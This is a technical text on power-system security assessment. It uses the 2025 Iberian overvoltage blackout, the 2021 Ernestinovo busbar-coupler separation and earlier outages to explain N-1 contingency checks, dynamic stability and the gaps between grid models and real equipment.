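### The swing equation and loss of synchronism

A conventional generator has a heavy rotor that turns in step with the grid's alternating voltage. The turbine drives it with mechanical power $P_m$, and the grid draws electrical power $P_e$ from it. When the two differ, the rotor speeds up or slows down according to the swing equation:

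$$\frac{2H}{\omega_s}\frac{d^2\delta}{dt^2} = P_m - P_e - D\frac{d\delta}{dt}, \qquad P_e = \frac{V_1V_2}{X}\sin\delta .$$

Here $\delta$ is the rotor's angle relative to the rest of the grid, $\omega_s$ is the normal speed (314 radians per second at 50 Hz), and $X$ is the reactance between the generator and the grid. The inertia constant $H$ is the energy stored in the rotor divided by the generator's rating, and $D$ is the damping. A power-flow calculation assumes a constant angle and $P_m = P_e$, so $H$ and $D$ do not affect its result.

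Suppose a generator sends 1.0 per unit of power to a large grid through a transformer and two parallel lines. Both voltages are 1.0 per unit, and the total reactance is 0.5 with both lines in service and 0.667 with one. The angle between the generator and grid voltages is 30 degrees, and if one line is lost, a new equilibrium exists at 42 degrees. An N-1 check accepts this schedule if the remaining line's rating is high enough.

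Lines often fail through a short circuit. If one occurs at the generator's end of a line, almost no power can leave the generator until the breakers disconnect that line, but the turbine keeps driving the rotor during that time. With $H = 4$ seconds and no damping, the angle grows by about $19.6\,t^2$ radians in $t$ seconds. Once the breakers open, the other line slows the rotor, but only while the angle is below 138 degrees. Beyond that angle, $1.5\sin\delta$ is less than 1.0 and the rotor accelerates again. The generator has then lost synchronism, and relays have to disconnect it.

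The generator stays in step if the remaining line can take back the energy that the rotor gained during the fault:

$$1.0\,(\delta_c - \delta_0) \;\le\; \int_{\delta_c}^{\delta_m} (1.5\sin\delta - 1.0)\,d\delta ,$$

where $\delta_0$ is 30 degrees, $\delta_m$ is 138 degrees and $\delta_c$ is the angle when the breakers open, all converted to radians. The largest $\delta_c$ that meets this condition is 59 degrees, which the rotor reaches after 0.16 seconds. The generator survives if the breakers take 0.1 seconds and loses synchronism if they take 0.2. The power-flow solutions before and after the fault are the same in both cases.

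### Oscillations, frequency and fast voltage changes

After a small disturbance, a rotor swings around its resting angle like a weight on a spring. Groups of generators can also swing against each other across a continent, which engineers call an inter-area oscillation. The damping ratio $\zeta$ determines how quickly the swings die out. Each swing is $e^{-2\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}$ times as large as the one before, which is 28% at a damping ratio of 20%, 73% at 5% and 94% at 1%. With negative damping, the swings grow. Some generators have power system stabilizers, extra controls that add damping.

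In a forced oscillation, a piece of equipment keeps driving the swings. One example is a faulty control in an inverter, the electronic device that connects a solar or wind plant to the grid. Measures against natural oscillations may not work against forced ones, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, a US research institute. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish utilities with a stake in the matter, sponsored the review.

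Adding up the swing equations of all generators gives the rate at which frequency falls after a sudden loss of power $\Delta P$:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E},$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency and $E$ is the energy stored in all the rotors. Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, puts $E$ for mainland Spain at about 57,100 megawatt-seconds. If Spain stood alone and lost 3,000 MW of solar power, its frequency would start to fall at 1.3 Hz per second. It would reach 49 Hz in less than a second unless something responded. The connection to France normally prevents this, because rotors all over Europe share the loss.

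A fast voltage change can cause a relay to disconnect a plant before the grid settles, even when the power-flow equations have an acceptable solution. This differs from static voltage collapse, in which the equations have no solution. EPRI gives 10 to 60 seconds as the typical delay before an automatic transformer first adjusts voltage, but some plants disconnect the moment their voltage passes a threshold. The relay may also measure voltage inside the plant, where it can be too high while the transmission voltage is normal.

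| Hazard | Data that a power flow does not use | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of synchronism | Inertia, generator controls, fault location, breaker speed | Simulation of the seconds after each fault |
| Poorly damped oscillation | Control settings of generators and inverters, stabilizers in service | Damping of each natural mode from linearized equations, plus measurements to locate forced oscillations |
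| Frequency decline | Stored energy, largest likely loss, speed of reserves | Simulation of the total power imbalance over seconds to minutes |
| Fast voltage change | Relay settings and delays, voltages inside plants, control modes | Simulation of the network with its controls and relays |

### Flow caps and minimum numbers of units

A unit-commitment solver works with linear inequalities and cannot run a simulation for each schedule it considers. As Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, point out, a conventional dynamic assessment needs a separate nonlinear simulation for every event, relay setting and operating point. Engineers therefore run the simulations in advance and give the solver a simple rule based on the results, usually in one of two forms:

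$$\sum_{l \in I} f_{lt} \le F_I, \qquad\qquad \sum_{g \in R} x_{gt} \ge N_R .$$

The first caps the total flow over a group of lines $I$, and the second requires at least $N_R$ generators in region $R$ to run.

In the example with two parallel lines, the generator can survive a fault of 0.2 seconds if its output is at most about 0.88. An engineer would give the scheduler this number as a cap, even though the remaining line could carry up to 1.5 in a steady state. The cap is only right for the conditions in the simulation. If $H$ drops from 4 to 3 seconds, the safe output falls to about 0.80, but the solver still accepts 0.88.

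Spain used the second form for voltage control. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, explains in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) that it sets the minimum conventional generation for all 24 hours of each day, based on expected demand, exchanges with other countries and the plants available. If the market has not selected enough suitable units, the operator adds more. Such a minimum protects the grid only if each unit supplies the voltage control that the engineers assumed.

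### Spain's voltage limits and voltage control

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal shut down. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators, which published its final report in March 2026. The panel's briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes the blackout as Europe's first caused by overvoltage and attributes it to several interacting factors.

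Overvoltage comes from the capacitance of power lines, which the single-line equations for the DC model left out. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that this capacitance produces a fairly steady amount of reactive power, because the amount depends on the voltage, not the current. A lightly loaded line can therefore produce more reactive power than it consumes, which raises the voltage. Something nearby has to absorb the surplus, because reactive power does not travel well over long distances.

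Wind and solar plants supplied about 70% of Spain's generation that day, much of it in the south-west, where few conventional plants were running. Spanish rules required renewable plants to operate at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their active output regardless of the voltage. Albustami and Taha calculate that at a power factor of 0.98, a plant that cuts its output by 100 MW absorbs about 20 Mvar less reactive power, which raises the voltage even if it is already too high. In Portugal, renewable plants above 1 MW helped control voltage, and Bialek reports that the country had no voltage problems until the collapse of Spain's grid caused its own to collapse.

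Nuclear, coal, gas and large hydro plants did have to regulate voltage in Spain, but the rule was loose. EPRI explains that a unit complied if it met its requirement in 75% of the five-minute samples in each hour. A unit could miss its target throughout a 90-second emergency and still comply. The rule did not specify how fast a unit had to respond, and units faced no financial penalty for failing to meet it.

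Operators could also absorb reactive power with shunt reactors, large coils that they connect to the grid when the voltage is high. Spanish operators switched these reactors by hand, whereas about half of those in France can connect automatically when the voltage rises fast.

The upper voltage limit on Spain's 400 kV grid was 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Power Magazine reports that generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The grid's limit was therefore at most 5 kV below the voltage at which generators were allowed to disconnect, and for some plants there was no margin. A steady-state check against the 435 kV limit would accept 434 kV, although a small further rise could disconnect generators.

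Warning signs preceded the blackout. EPRI describes an evening six days earlier when the voltage in the south-west rose by around 20 kV in less than two minutes and passed 440 kV in places, and some grid users disconnected. On the morning of the blackout, Red Eléctrica recorded a rise of about 30 kV in five minutes at some substations. Railway transformers tripped during that rise, even though the transmission voltage at those substations was within its limits.

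### How damping the oscillations raised the voltage

At 12:03, voltage, frequency and power in Iberia began to oscillate at 0.63 Hz. The oscillation lasted almost five minutes, and voltages ranged from 375 to 410 kV across the affected substations. Investigators later identified it as a forced oscillation. Red Eléctrica traced it to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz that was producing about 250 MW, and suspected a fault in the plant's controls. During the episode, the damping ratio of Europe's natural 0.2 Hz oscillation fell from 20% to 5%.

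A 0.2 Hz oscillation followed at 12:19, with generators in Iberia swinging against those in eastern Europe for about three minutes. Rouco estimates its damping at 1% and reports that the power exchanged with France varied by 1,480 MW peak to peak.

Red Eléctrica responded to both episodes under a protocol agreed with the French operator. It reconnected about ten transmission lines to strengthen the network, cut exports to France by 1,300 MW in total and to Portugal by 545 MW, and set the direct-current link with France to a constant flow. It also disconnected shunt reactors, because the swings had pulled the voltage down.

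The oscillations stopped, but most of these measures raised the voltage. The reconnected lines added capacitance and took load off other lines, which then consumed less reactive power. Lower exports reduced the flows further. Some of the reactors were out of service, so the grid also absorbed less reactive power.

The way Red Eléctrica cut the exports added to the problem. Its balancing system treats Spain as a single node and accepts the cheapest offers to reduce output, wherever the plants are. These came mostly from solar plants in the south running at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed less reactive power as their output fell. Power from the south also crosses much of the country to reach France, so the cut reduced the load on many lines. Red Eléctrica was therefore using a single-bus model in real grid operation, and the model left out the plant locations that determined the effect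 on voltage.

From 12:22, operators switched reactors back in as the voltage rose. They also decided to start another gas plant in Andalusia, which needed an hour and a half to start up. By 12:32, according to ENTSO-E, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service, and there was no time to switch in the rest by hand. The oscillations had ended, and Power Magazine reports that voltages had settled below 420 kV.

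### The trips between 12:32:00 and 12:33:24

The table combines the figures from ENTSO-E's briefing with the more detailed accounts of Bialek and Albustami and Taha.

| Time | Event | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output | about 500 MW |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar units disconnect or cut output, for unknown reasons | 208 MW |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Net demand in local networks rises, partly because rooftop solar disconnects | about 317 MW |
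| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and cuts off wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres | 928 MW |

Albustami and Taha estimate that the first 500 MW reduction removed about 100 Mvar of reactive absorption. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing another 165 Mvar. Just before that transformer tripped, the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, within even Portugal's stricter limit. EPRI considers it most likely that the voltage rose faster than the transformer could automatically adjust, making the voltage excessive on the 220 kV side, where the relay responded.

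Each trip removed more absorption and reduced the flow on the lines, so the voltage rose at the plants that were still running. Many of them disconnected too early because their relay settings did not meet the requirements. Bialek states that transmission voltages stayed below 435 kV until 12:33:18. Modern Power Systems reports 435.4 kV for the first Badajoz trip, but adds that the loss of the plants may already have affected that reading.

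The Granada, Badajoz and later trips add up to 2,010 MW. According to Rouco, Spanish rules require the grid to withstand the loss of 3,000 MW after a short circuit. The loss of active power was therefore below that limit, but the limit does not cover the loss of reactive absorption.

At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and their frequency fell. Automatic systems cut off customers to restore the balance of active power. This made the overvoltage worse because it removed loads that absorbed reactive power and further reduced the power flowing through the lines. But the panel concluded that blocking this response would not have prevented the blackout. The alternating-current lines to France opened at 12:33:21 and the direct-current link at 12:33:24.

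The panel's simulations show that more inertia would not have saved the grid either. In the swing equation, a larger inertia constant $H$ makes the rotor angles change more slowly, but it does not replace the lost generators, and losing them weakens the torque that keeps the rotors synchronized.

Europe's incident scale did not record an overvoltage in Spain because it counts only violations that last more than 30 seconds. The voltage exceeded 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to a passage of the final report reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). The earlier oscillations did not meet any of the scale's criteria either.

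### What the day-ahead security study tested

The grid met its written security criteria that morning. Digital Substation's summary of the final report states that the grid was N-1 secure in all the grid operators' coordination calculations. Red Eléctrica (2026) also stresses that the panel found that all the analyses met the required criteria and did not list the schedule among the causes.

The day before, Red Eléctrica calculated how many voltage-controlling generators it needed and where. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) says the calculation assumed that every generator would meet its legal obligations. It therefore did not test whether the scheduled generators would be sufficient if some fell short of those obligations.

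Strategic Energy reports that Red Eléctrica had selected ten units, three nuclear and seven gas-fired, and that one became unavailable on 27 April. According to EPRI, that unit was one of only two meant to control voltage in the south-west, and the operator did not schedule a replacement. Bialek mentions a replacement that failed to connect in time. This may be the Andalusian plant that operators called on after the oscillations.

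EPRI found no information in the investigation reports published up to October 2025 on which network layout and generation pattern Red Eléctrica had studied, so it is unclear whether the study covered the return to service of so many lines. EPRI also lists what an accurate study may need, including generator controls, transformer adjustments and the protection of inverters and small generators, but does not establish how much of this Red Eléctrica simulated for 28 April.

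The blackout shows a gap in security assessment, not a failure of a learned tool. The DC model alone does not explain it, because a full AC check of the 12:32 state would have found the voltages within their limits. To predict the trips, a study would also have needed the relay settings, the voltages inside the plants and the speed of each control. Some of this information was wrong or missing, which is a model gap. The 435 kV limit and the 75% rule are requirement gaps, because a grid could satisfy both and still have almost no protection against a fast rise in voltage.

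A better steady-state calculation might still have given some warning. Rouco estimated how much renewable output in the south could disconnect before voltage rose uncontrollably, the reverse of adding load until voltage collapses. With the grid as it was at 12:30, the margin at one 400 kV substation near Seville was 1,268 MW. The trips Rouco lists total 1,635 MW.

### The dispute over responsibility

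Red Eléctrica blames the generators. It says that conventional plants did not absorb the required reactive power, and that at least nine disconnections were incorrect because the transmission voltage was within its limits. It describes the result as at least an N-9 event, far beyond the N-1 standard it operates the grid to. The panel did find that several conventional units had missed the 75% requirement and that many relay settings were wrong. Red Eléctrica also cites simulations by panel members from outside the company, in which the blackout did not happen when those units absorbed more reactive power.

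The N-9 count is less persuasive as a measure of bad luck because the disconnections were not separate failures. Each one raised the voltage for the next. In a grid prone to such a chain, a single trip can start it. Red Eléctrica could not have predicted the whole sequence without knowing the relay settings, but a check that assumes the other plants stay connected after the first loss will miss the chain.

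Aelec, the association that represents the generating companies Iberdrola and Endesa, argues that Red Eléctrica had enough conventional plants available but scheduled too few, leaving the grid with "limited synchronous capacity and an unbalanced geographical distribution" (Power Technology). It also says it has evidence that its members complied with the rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025). EPRI confirms that the number of large voltage-controlling generators in service was the lowest recorded in 2025.

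Rouco's study, which Endesa and Iberdrola commissioned, supports their case with a simulation. With the schedule of 30 April, when five gas-fired units ran in Andalusia, the margin at the same substation rises from 1,268 to 2,758 MW. Undoing the line and reactor switching between 12:00 and 12:30 raises it to 2,964 MW. The 2,964 MW figure is harder to use against Red Eléctrica, because that switching was part of the response to the oscillations. The utilities also supplied the grid data. The simulation does not show whether the units that did run performed as they should.

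Both sides may be right. Spain's energy minister, Sara Aagesen, said in June 2025 that voltage control was insufficient because the operator had scheduled too little, the scheduled plants had delivered too little, or both. Either more plants or better performance from the scheduled ones would have provided more voltage control.

Missing data make it harder to divide the blame. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's statement that it could not determine why some units tripped because their owners had no fault records. Clocks at different sites also differed too much to establish the exact order of some events.

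ENTSO-E leaves the question of liability to the national authorities. In April 2026, Spain's competition and energy regulator opened proceedings over possible breaches by Red Eléctrica and several generating companies. APD's *Blackout of 28-A* lists Iberdrola and Endesa among those generating companies. When Bialek wrote in August, the regulator had not announced any results.

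## Contingencies missing from the list

The Spanish grid passed its N-1 calculations on the morning of the 2025 blackout. These calculations cover only the failures on the operator's contingency list, and they can simulate a failure only if the equipment is in the network model. An operator can therefore hold a valid certificate for a grid that would split after losing one piece of equipment, as was the case in continental Europe in January 2021.

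### How an N-1 check works

The check starts with the flows that a schedule produces when all equipment is in service. A program then removes one listed element at a time, calculates the new flow on each remaining line and compares it with that line's limit.

Under the DC model, the program does not have to solve the network again for each outage. If line $k$ carries $f_k$ and line $l$ carries $f_l$, the flow on line $l$ after the loss of line $k$ is

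$$f_l^{(k)} = f_l + \text{LODF}_{lk}\, f_k, \qquad \text{LODF}_{lk} = \frac{p_{lk}}{1-p_{kk}} .$$

LODF stands for line outage distribution factor, the fraction of line $k$'s flow that moves to line $l$ when line $k$ goes out. If one extra megawatt enters the grid at one end of line $k$ and leaves at the other while every line is in service, $p_{lk}$ is the share that travels over line $l$ and $p_{kk}$ is the share over line $k$ itself.

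The formula simulates the outage without removing the line. The program adds power $t$ at one end of line $k$ and withdraws it at the other. It sets $t$ so that line $k$ carries exactly $t$ and exchanges nothing with the rest of the grid, which requires $f_k + p_{kk}t = t$, or $t = f_k/(1-p_{kk})$. The flow on line $l$ then changes by $p_{lk}t$. If line $k$ is the only link between two parts of the grid, losing it separates them, and the formula is undefined because $p_{kk} = 1$.

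The factors do not depend on the schedule. The program uses them to test whether

$$|f_l^{(k)}| \le F_l^{\text{em}}$$

for every line and every listed outage. The emergency limit $F_l^{\text{em}}$ is often higher than the permanent limit, because it allows for transitory overloads. If an outage would push a line past its emergency limit, the operator has to change the schedule before anything fails.

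For example, three identical parallel lines might each carry 60 MW and have an emergency limit of 100 MW. An extra megawatt divides equally among them, so every $p$ is 1/3 and every outage factor is $(1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2$. Losing one line leaves $60 + 30 = 90$ MW on each of the others, so the schedule passes.

Suppose two of the lines end at the same busbar, the metal bar that joins lines inside a substation. A fault on that bar makes the protection disconnect both lines, and the third has to carry 180 MW. If this fault is not on the list, the check still accepts the schedule.

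Adding up the results of the single outages does not reveal the danger either, because it puts only $60 + 30 + 30 = 120$ MW on the third line. The actual load is higher because, once the first line is out, the second carries 90 MW instead of 60, and all of it moves to the third when the second fails. A program therefore has to calculate each combined failure separately.

Testing every combination of outages would take too long. A grid with 10,000 elements has about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion groups of three. At one second per AC solution, one processor would need less than three hours for the single outages but about 19 months for the pairs. Protecting against more failures also restricts the schedule. The three lines can carry 200 MW in total if they must survive any single outage, but only 100 MW if they must also survive the busbar fault.

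The "1" in N-1 refers to one failure, which may disconnect several elements. FERC and NERC (2012), in their report on a blackout in Arizona and California, quote a federal order under which a simulation should remove every element that the protection removes to isolate one faulty element. Under this rule, the busbar fault belongs on an N-1 list even though it disconnects two lines.

### Four ways to miss a contingency

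If an element is missing from the network model, the software cannot simulate its loss or calculate whether another failure would overload it. As with the lines in a single-bus model, this is both a model gap and a requirement gap.

If an element is in the model but not on the contingency list, the software checks its normal flow against the limit but never simulates its outage. This gap is in the requirements, and it can exist even if the model is perfect.

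Engineers may also leave out a combined failure because they judge it not credible, usually by assuming that the elements fail independently. Suppose each element fails about once in 11 years, a probability of $10^{-5}$ per hour. If failures are independent, both elements of a given pair fail in the same hour about once in a million years. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disconnects both, such as a shared busbar or tower, the pair fails together about once in 1,100 years. A grid with a thousand such pairs would have nearly one double failure a year.

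Finally, a screening method may wrongly drop a contingency that is on the list. This is an evaluation gap.

### Learned screening and the full re-check

Screening saves time by testing only the outages that seem dangerous. A conventional score adds up the squares of each line's loading after an outage, measured as a fraction of its limit. An outage that loads one line to 120% of its limit and nine others to 20% scores 1.8, while an outage that loads all ten lines to 60% scores 3.6. The harmless outage ranks higher, so a program that tests only the top-ranked outages may skip the one that causes an overload.

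A learned screen replaces the score with a prediction. A model learns from past days on which a full check identified the outages that caused overloads. It then uses the forecast demand, the available generators and the lines under maintenance to estimate each outage's probability of causing an overload. The program drops every outage whose probability is below a chosen threshold.

Dangerous outages are rare, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a model that screens for them. If 20 of 10,000 outages are dangerous, a model that labels every outage harmless is right 99.8% of the time. Even a model with a 99% chance of catching each dangerous outage has about an 18% chance of missing at least one of the 20, assuming independent errors.

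The model can also fail when conditions differ from its training data. Suppose the three parallel lines carried about 40 MW each on all past days. Losing one then put 60 MW on each of the others, so the model learned to treat these outages as harmless. On a day with 70 MW per line, losing one puts 105 MW on each of the others, but the screen has already dropped that outage.

The full re-check of Xavier and colleagues corrects this error by testing the finished schedule against every listed outage. With 10,000 lines, applying the outage factors takes about 100 million multiplications for each hour of the schedule, which a modern computer can do in about a second. The re-check finds the 105 MW flow, and after another solve the new schedule has at most 66.7 MW on each line.

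The busbar fault would now put 200 MW on the third line, but the re-check does not reveal this. The re-check guarantees only that the screen has not shortened the list. Because it uses the same list and network model as the solver, it cannot find an element missing from the model, an element nobody listed or a combination engineers dismissed.

### The busbar coupler at Ernestinovo

On the afternoon of 8 January 2021, about 5,800 MW was flowing from south-eastern Europe to the north-west. Demand was low in the Balkans because the weather was warm and some countries had just celebrated Orthodox Christmas, while central and western Europe were cold. Part of this power passed through Ernestinovo, a Croatian substation with two 400 kV busbars. Lines from Bosnia and Serbia connected to one busbar, and lines towards Hungary and the rest of Croatia connected to the other. The power crossed between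 them through a busbar coupler, a connection with its own circuit breaker.

According to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021), a report by a panel of grid operators and regulators, the Croatian operator HOPS represented the substation's two busbars as a single node in its day-ahead and intraday forecast models. A node has one voltage and no internal flow, so the software could not calculate the current through the coupler or simulate the coupler's loss.

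HOPS's real-time control system ran an automatic N-1 calculation every minute, but the calculation did not include the loss of any coupler. Staff could simulate such a loss only by hand, in a separate study mode. The model used in the forecasts also left out the coupler.

HOPS did not class the loss of a coupler as an ordinary contingency. The panel accepts that couplers rarely fail and that leaving them off the list is usually appropriate. At Ernestinovo, however, a relay was set to open the coupler if its current stayed above 2,080 A for five seconds, to protect a measuring device rated at 1,600 A. A low rate of random failure does not justify ignoring a coupler that will open whenever its current is high enough.

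The coupler was also carrying more current than usual. One of the two lines to Hungary had been out of service since 5 January because of a faulty circuit breaker. The panel estimates that the coupler would have carried about 600 A less with that line in operation.

### The alarms and the dispatchers' judgment

Between 12:00 and 13:00, the current hovered around 1,536 A, the level of the first alarm, and set it off more than 50 times. The last alarm came at 12:56:57. After that, the current triggered no new alarms because it stayed above the threshold instead of crossing it again.

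The dispatchers decided to keep monitoring because the intraday forecast showed no significant change over the next few hours and the flow was similar to the previous day's. They also considered the calm weather and long-term fault statistics, which are relevant to random failures but not to a relay that responds to current.

HOPS did calculate by hand what would happen to the coupler if a line failed. The worst case was the loss of the 400 kV line between Novi Sad and Subotica in Serbia, which would raise the coupler's current to 1,930 A. That figure was within the permitted limits, but it was based on the forecast. At 13:30, the measured current was 1,664 A, 147 A higher than the forecast of 1,517 A. The dispatchers considered this a good match and the forecast reliable. Adding the same 147 A to 1,930 A gives 2,077 A, only 3 A below the relay's setting.

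Shortly after 14:00, the current rose from 1,736 to 1,931 A in one minute and set off a second alarm, at 1,920 A. The panel traces the increase partly to imbalances between generation and demand in several countries, which pushed more power north-west than the markets had scheduled. The regional and national control centres discussed connecting a line to the other busbar to relieve the coupler. They did not calculate the effect of losing the coupler, because adapting a model by hand would have taken too long.

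They also believed the current was still far enough below the relay's limit. Their screens refreshed only every ten seconds, so the last value displayed before the coupler opened was 1,922 A. At 14:04:21, the relay measured more than 2,080 A, and five seconds later it opened the coupler.

### The cascade and the 5,800 MW imbalance

| Time | Equipment that disconnected | Country |
|---|---|---|
| 14:04:25.9 | Busbar coupler at Ernestinovo | Croatia |
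| 14:04:28.0 | Both 400/110 kV transformers at Ernestinovo | Croatia |
| 14:04:48.9 | 400 kV line Novi Sad–Subotica | Serbia |
| 14:04:51.9 | One 220 kV line | Romania |
| 14:04:53.8 | Two parallel 220 kV circuits | Romania |
| 14:04:54.1–14:04:54.6 | Seven lines and one transformer | Bosnia, Croatia and Romania |
| 14:05:08.5–14:05:08.6 | Two 220 kV lines | Romania |

When the coupler opened, its current took the only remaining path between the busbars, through two transformers and the 110 kV network below them. The transformers overloaded and disconnected two seconds later. The power then moved to other lines and overloaded the one between Novi Sad and Subotica. Losing that line triggered angular instability between the two halves of the grid, and the remaining connections opened from the Ukrainian border to the Adriatic.

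The north-west now had a shortage of 5,800 MW and the south-east had a surplus of the same size. According to ENTSO-E's executive summary, frequency fell to 49.74 Hz in the north-west and rose to 50.6 Hz in the south-east. Automatic systems in France and Italy disconnected about 1,700 MW of industrial demand under contracts that allow this, and generators adjusted their output. Few other customers lost power, and operators reconnected the two areas at 15:08.

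### Would a complete list have prevented the split?

After the event, HOPS added the coupler to its models and repeated the N-1 calculations. The table gives the results for 13:30, taken from the main report and ENTSO-E's annexes, as a percentage of the current at which the protection acts.

| Data | Coupler, after loss of Novi Sad–Subotica | Novi Sad–Subotica, after loss of the coupler |
|---|---|---|
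| Day-ahead forecast | 84.5% | 84.3% |
| Intraday forecast | 94.1% | 91.6% |
| Real-time measurements | 128.6% | 127.4% |

The panel concludes that HOPS would have recognized the violation earlier if the coupler had been on its list. The table supports this only for the real-time check, which used current data. Both forecasts would have passed even with the coupler in the model, because they underestimated the flows.

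The real-time percentages are too high. HOPS's control system modelled only Croatia and part of the surrounding grid, which left fewer alternative paths for the power. In that model, losing the Serbian line moved 709 of its 920 MW to the coupler, an outage factor of 0.77. In the intraday model, which covered the whole continental grid, 293 of 848 MW moved to the coupler, a factor of 0.35. Combining this lower factor with the measured flows gives a rough estimate of $1{,}188 + 0.35 \times 920 \approx 1{,}510$ MW, which is still a violation but a small one, at about 102% of the relay's setting.

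SCC, a centre that runs security calculations for Serbia and several of its neighbours, also repeated the analysis, using a snapshot of the whole grid at 14:00 with the coupler included. It found that losing the coupler would load the Novi Sad–Subotica line to 114% of its permanent limit. By then, the forecasts had been off by up to 35 percentage points in the loading of individual elements.

A longer contingency list in Croatia might not have protected Serbia. The panel notes that the Serbian line failed after the loss of the coupler and both transformers, a combination it says the Serbian operator never had to consider. But these losses were not independent, because the opening of the coupler overloaded the transformers. An ordinary N-1 check stops after the first removal, but to predict this sequence, a check has to remove every element that the redirected power would disconnect and then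 recalculate the flows.

The panel made 22 recommendations, and ACER (2021), the European Union's agency for energy regulators, relays the panel's call for operators and regulators to follow them up. One would require the contingency list to include any transmission element, including a coupler, whose loss has cross-border effects and whose protection responds to current or voltage. Control systems would have to be able to simulate these losses. Another is for operators to model every element with a relevant flow limit. Several European operators already model a coupler as a line with very low impedance, so HOPS could have done the same in the existing data format.

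The panel also recommends that operators use relay settings as operational limits and share those settings with neighbouring operators. It asks for better intraday forecasts and for substation layouts that keep the flow through couplers low.

### The 2011 outage in Arizona and Southern California

On 8 September 2011, three parallel routes carried power into the San Diego area: a 500 kV route from Arizona, five 230 kV lines from the north, and lower-voltage lines through the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a local utility. At 15:27, the 500 kV line between Hassayampa and North Gila disconnected after a technician skipped a step while isolating equipment. Eleven minutes later, San Diego and parts of Arizona and Mexico had no power. The blackout affected about 2.7 million customers, some for up to 12 hours.

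The line was carrying 78% of its normal limit, and the grid should have survived its loss, as it had several times, most recently in July. But this time, the power that moved to IID's network overloaded two transformers in the Coachella Valley, and their relays disconnected them within 40 seconds. The relays acted at 127% of the normal rating, not far above the emergency rating of 110%, so operators had almost no time to respond. More lines and transformers then failed, and the power moved to the northern route.

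FERC and NERC found that some of the operators' seasonal, next-day and real-time studies did not adequately cover equipment below 100 kV or failures in neighbouring grids. The overloaded transformers connected IID's 230 kV lines to its 92 kV network. Because of that lower voltage, operators did not count them as part of the main transmission system, although some earlier studies had shown that they affected it. The studies therefore underestimated the effect of losing the 500 kV line.

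Nobody had studied the effect of an automatic scheme at the San Onofre nuclear plant that separated San Diego from the northern route when the current on the five lines stayed above 8,000 A. When the scheme acted, it cut the last major supply and led to the loss of both reactors.

Forty-four minutes before the line failed, IID's contingency software calculated that losing one Coachella Valley transformer would push the other past its relay's setting. This contingency was on the list, but the operator was not watching the display, and the alarm made no sound. Reducing the load on the transformers at that point could have limited the damage.

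### The 2006 disturbance in continental Europe

According to the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's energy regulator, the German operator E.ON Netz switched off a double 380 kV line on 4 November 2006 so that a cruise ship from Papenburg could pass safely. The operators involved had prepared the switching for the early hours of 5 November, but E.ON Netz moved it to the previous evening and told neighbouring operators very late. *System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, a report by UCTE, the association that then coordinated Europe's grid operators, found that E.ON Netz had not sufficiently checked whether the grid would be secure at the new time.

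After the switching, the grid no longer met the N-1 criterion in E.ON Netz's own area or on some of its lines to neighbouring operators. The flow on the line between Landesbergen and Wehrendorf was already close to the relay setting at the Wehrendorf substation, which another company ran. E.ON Netz did not take into account that the relay settings differed at the two ends of the line. The line disconnected at around 22:10, and others followed until the grid split into three parts. More than 15 million households lost power.

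In this case, the main omission was an adequate check for the new switching time. Flows could differ from those at the original time, so the earlier preparation did not establish that the switching was safe. UCTE recommended making regular N-1 simulations mandatory during operation, connecting them to the alarm system, and including failures in neighbouring grids. By 2021, HOPS was running such a simulation every minute, but it did not include the coupler at Ernestinovo.

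## Equipment that behaves differently from its model

A check can simulate every relevant outage and still accept an unsafe schedule if a power plant or a large customer reacts to the outage differently from its model. This is a model gap because the error is in the data that describe the equipment, such as the voltage at which it disconnects. The equations and the contingency list may both be right.

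### How a cleared fault becomes a larger loss

The N-1 formula for the flow on line $l$ after the loss of line $k$ assumes that generation and demand stay the same. If equipment reacts to the failure, the formula needs another term:

$$f_l^{(k)} = f_l + \text{LODF}_{lk}\,f_k + \sum_b \delta_{lb}^{k}\,\Delta p_b^{k} .$$

Here $\Delta p_b^k$ is the change in generation minus demand at bus $b$ after the failure, including any replacement power, and $\delta_{lb}^k$ is the share of that power that flows over line $l$. An ordinary N-1 check sets the last term to zero. Engineers can estimate that term with a dynamic simulation, but the result depends on the model of each plant.

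Suppose ten solar plants near a line produce 150 MW each. A short circuit on the line pulls their voltage down to 0.6 per unit until the breakers clear the fault 0.07 seconds later. In the submitted models, the inverters disconnect only if the voltage stays below 0.5 per unit for 0.15 seconds, so the simulation shows every plant staying connected, and the line's outage passes as an ordinary contingency.

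The real inverters, however, disconnect as soon as the voltage falls below 0.7, so all ten plants trip and the grid loses 1,500 MW as well as the line. If the schedule holds 1,000 MW of reserve for the largest listed loss, it is 500 MW short. The replacement power can also overload the network. If the outage alone leaves 400 MW on another line with a limit of 700 MW, and 30% of the replacement power crosses that line, its flow rises to 850 MW.

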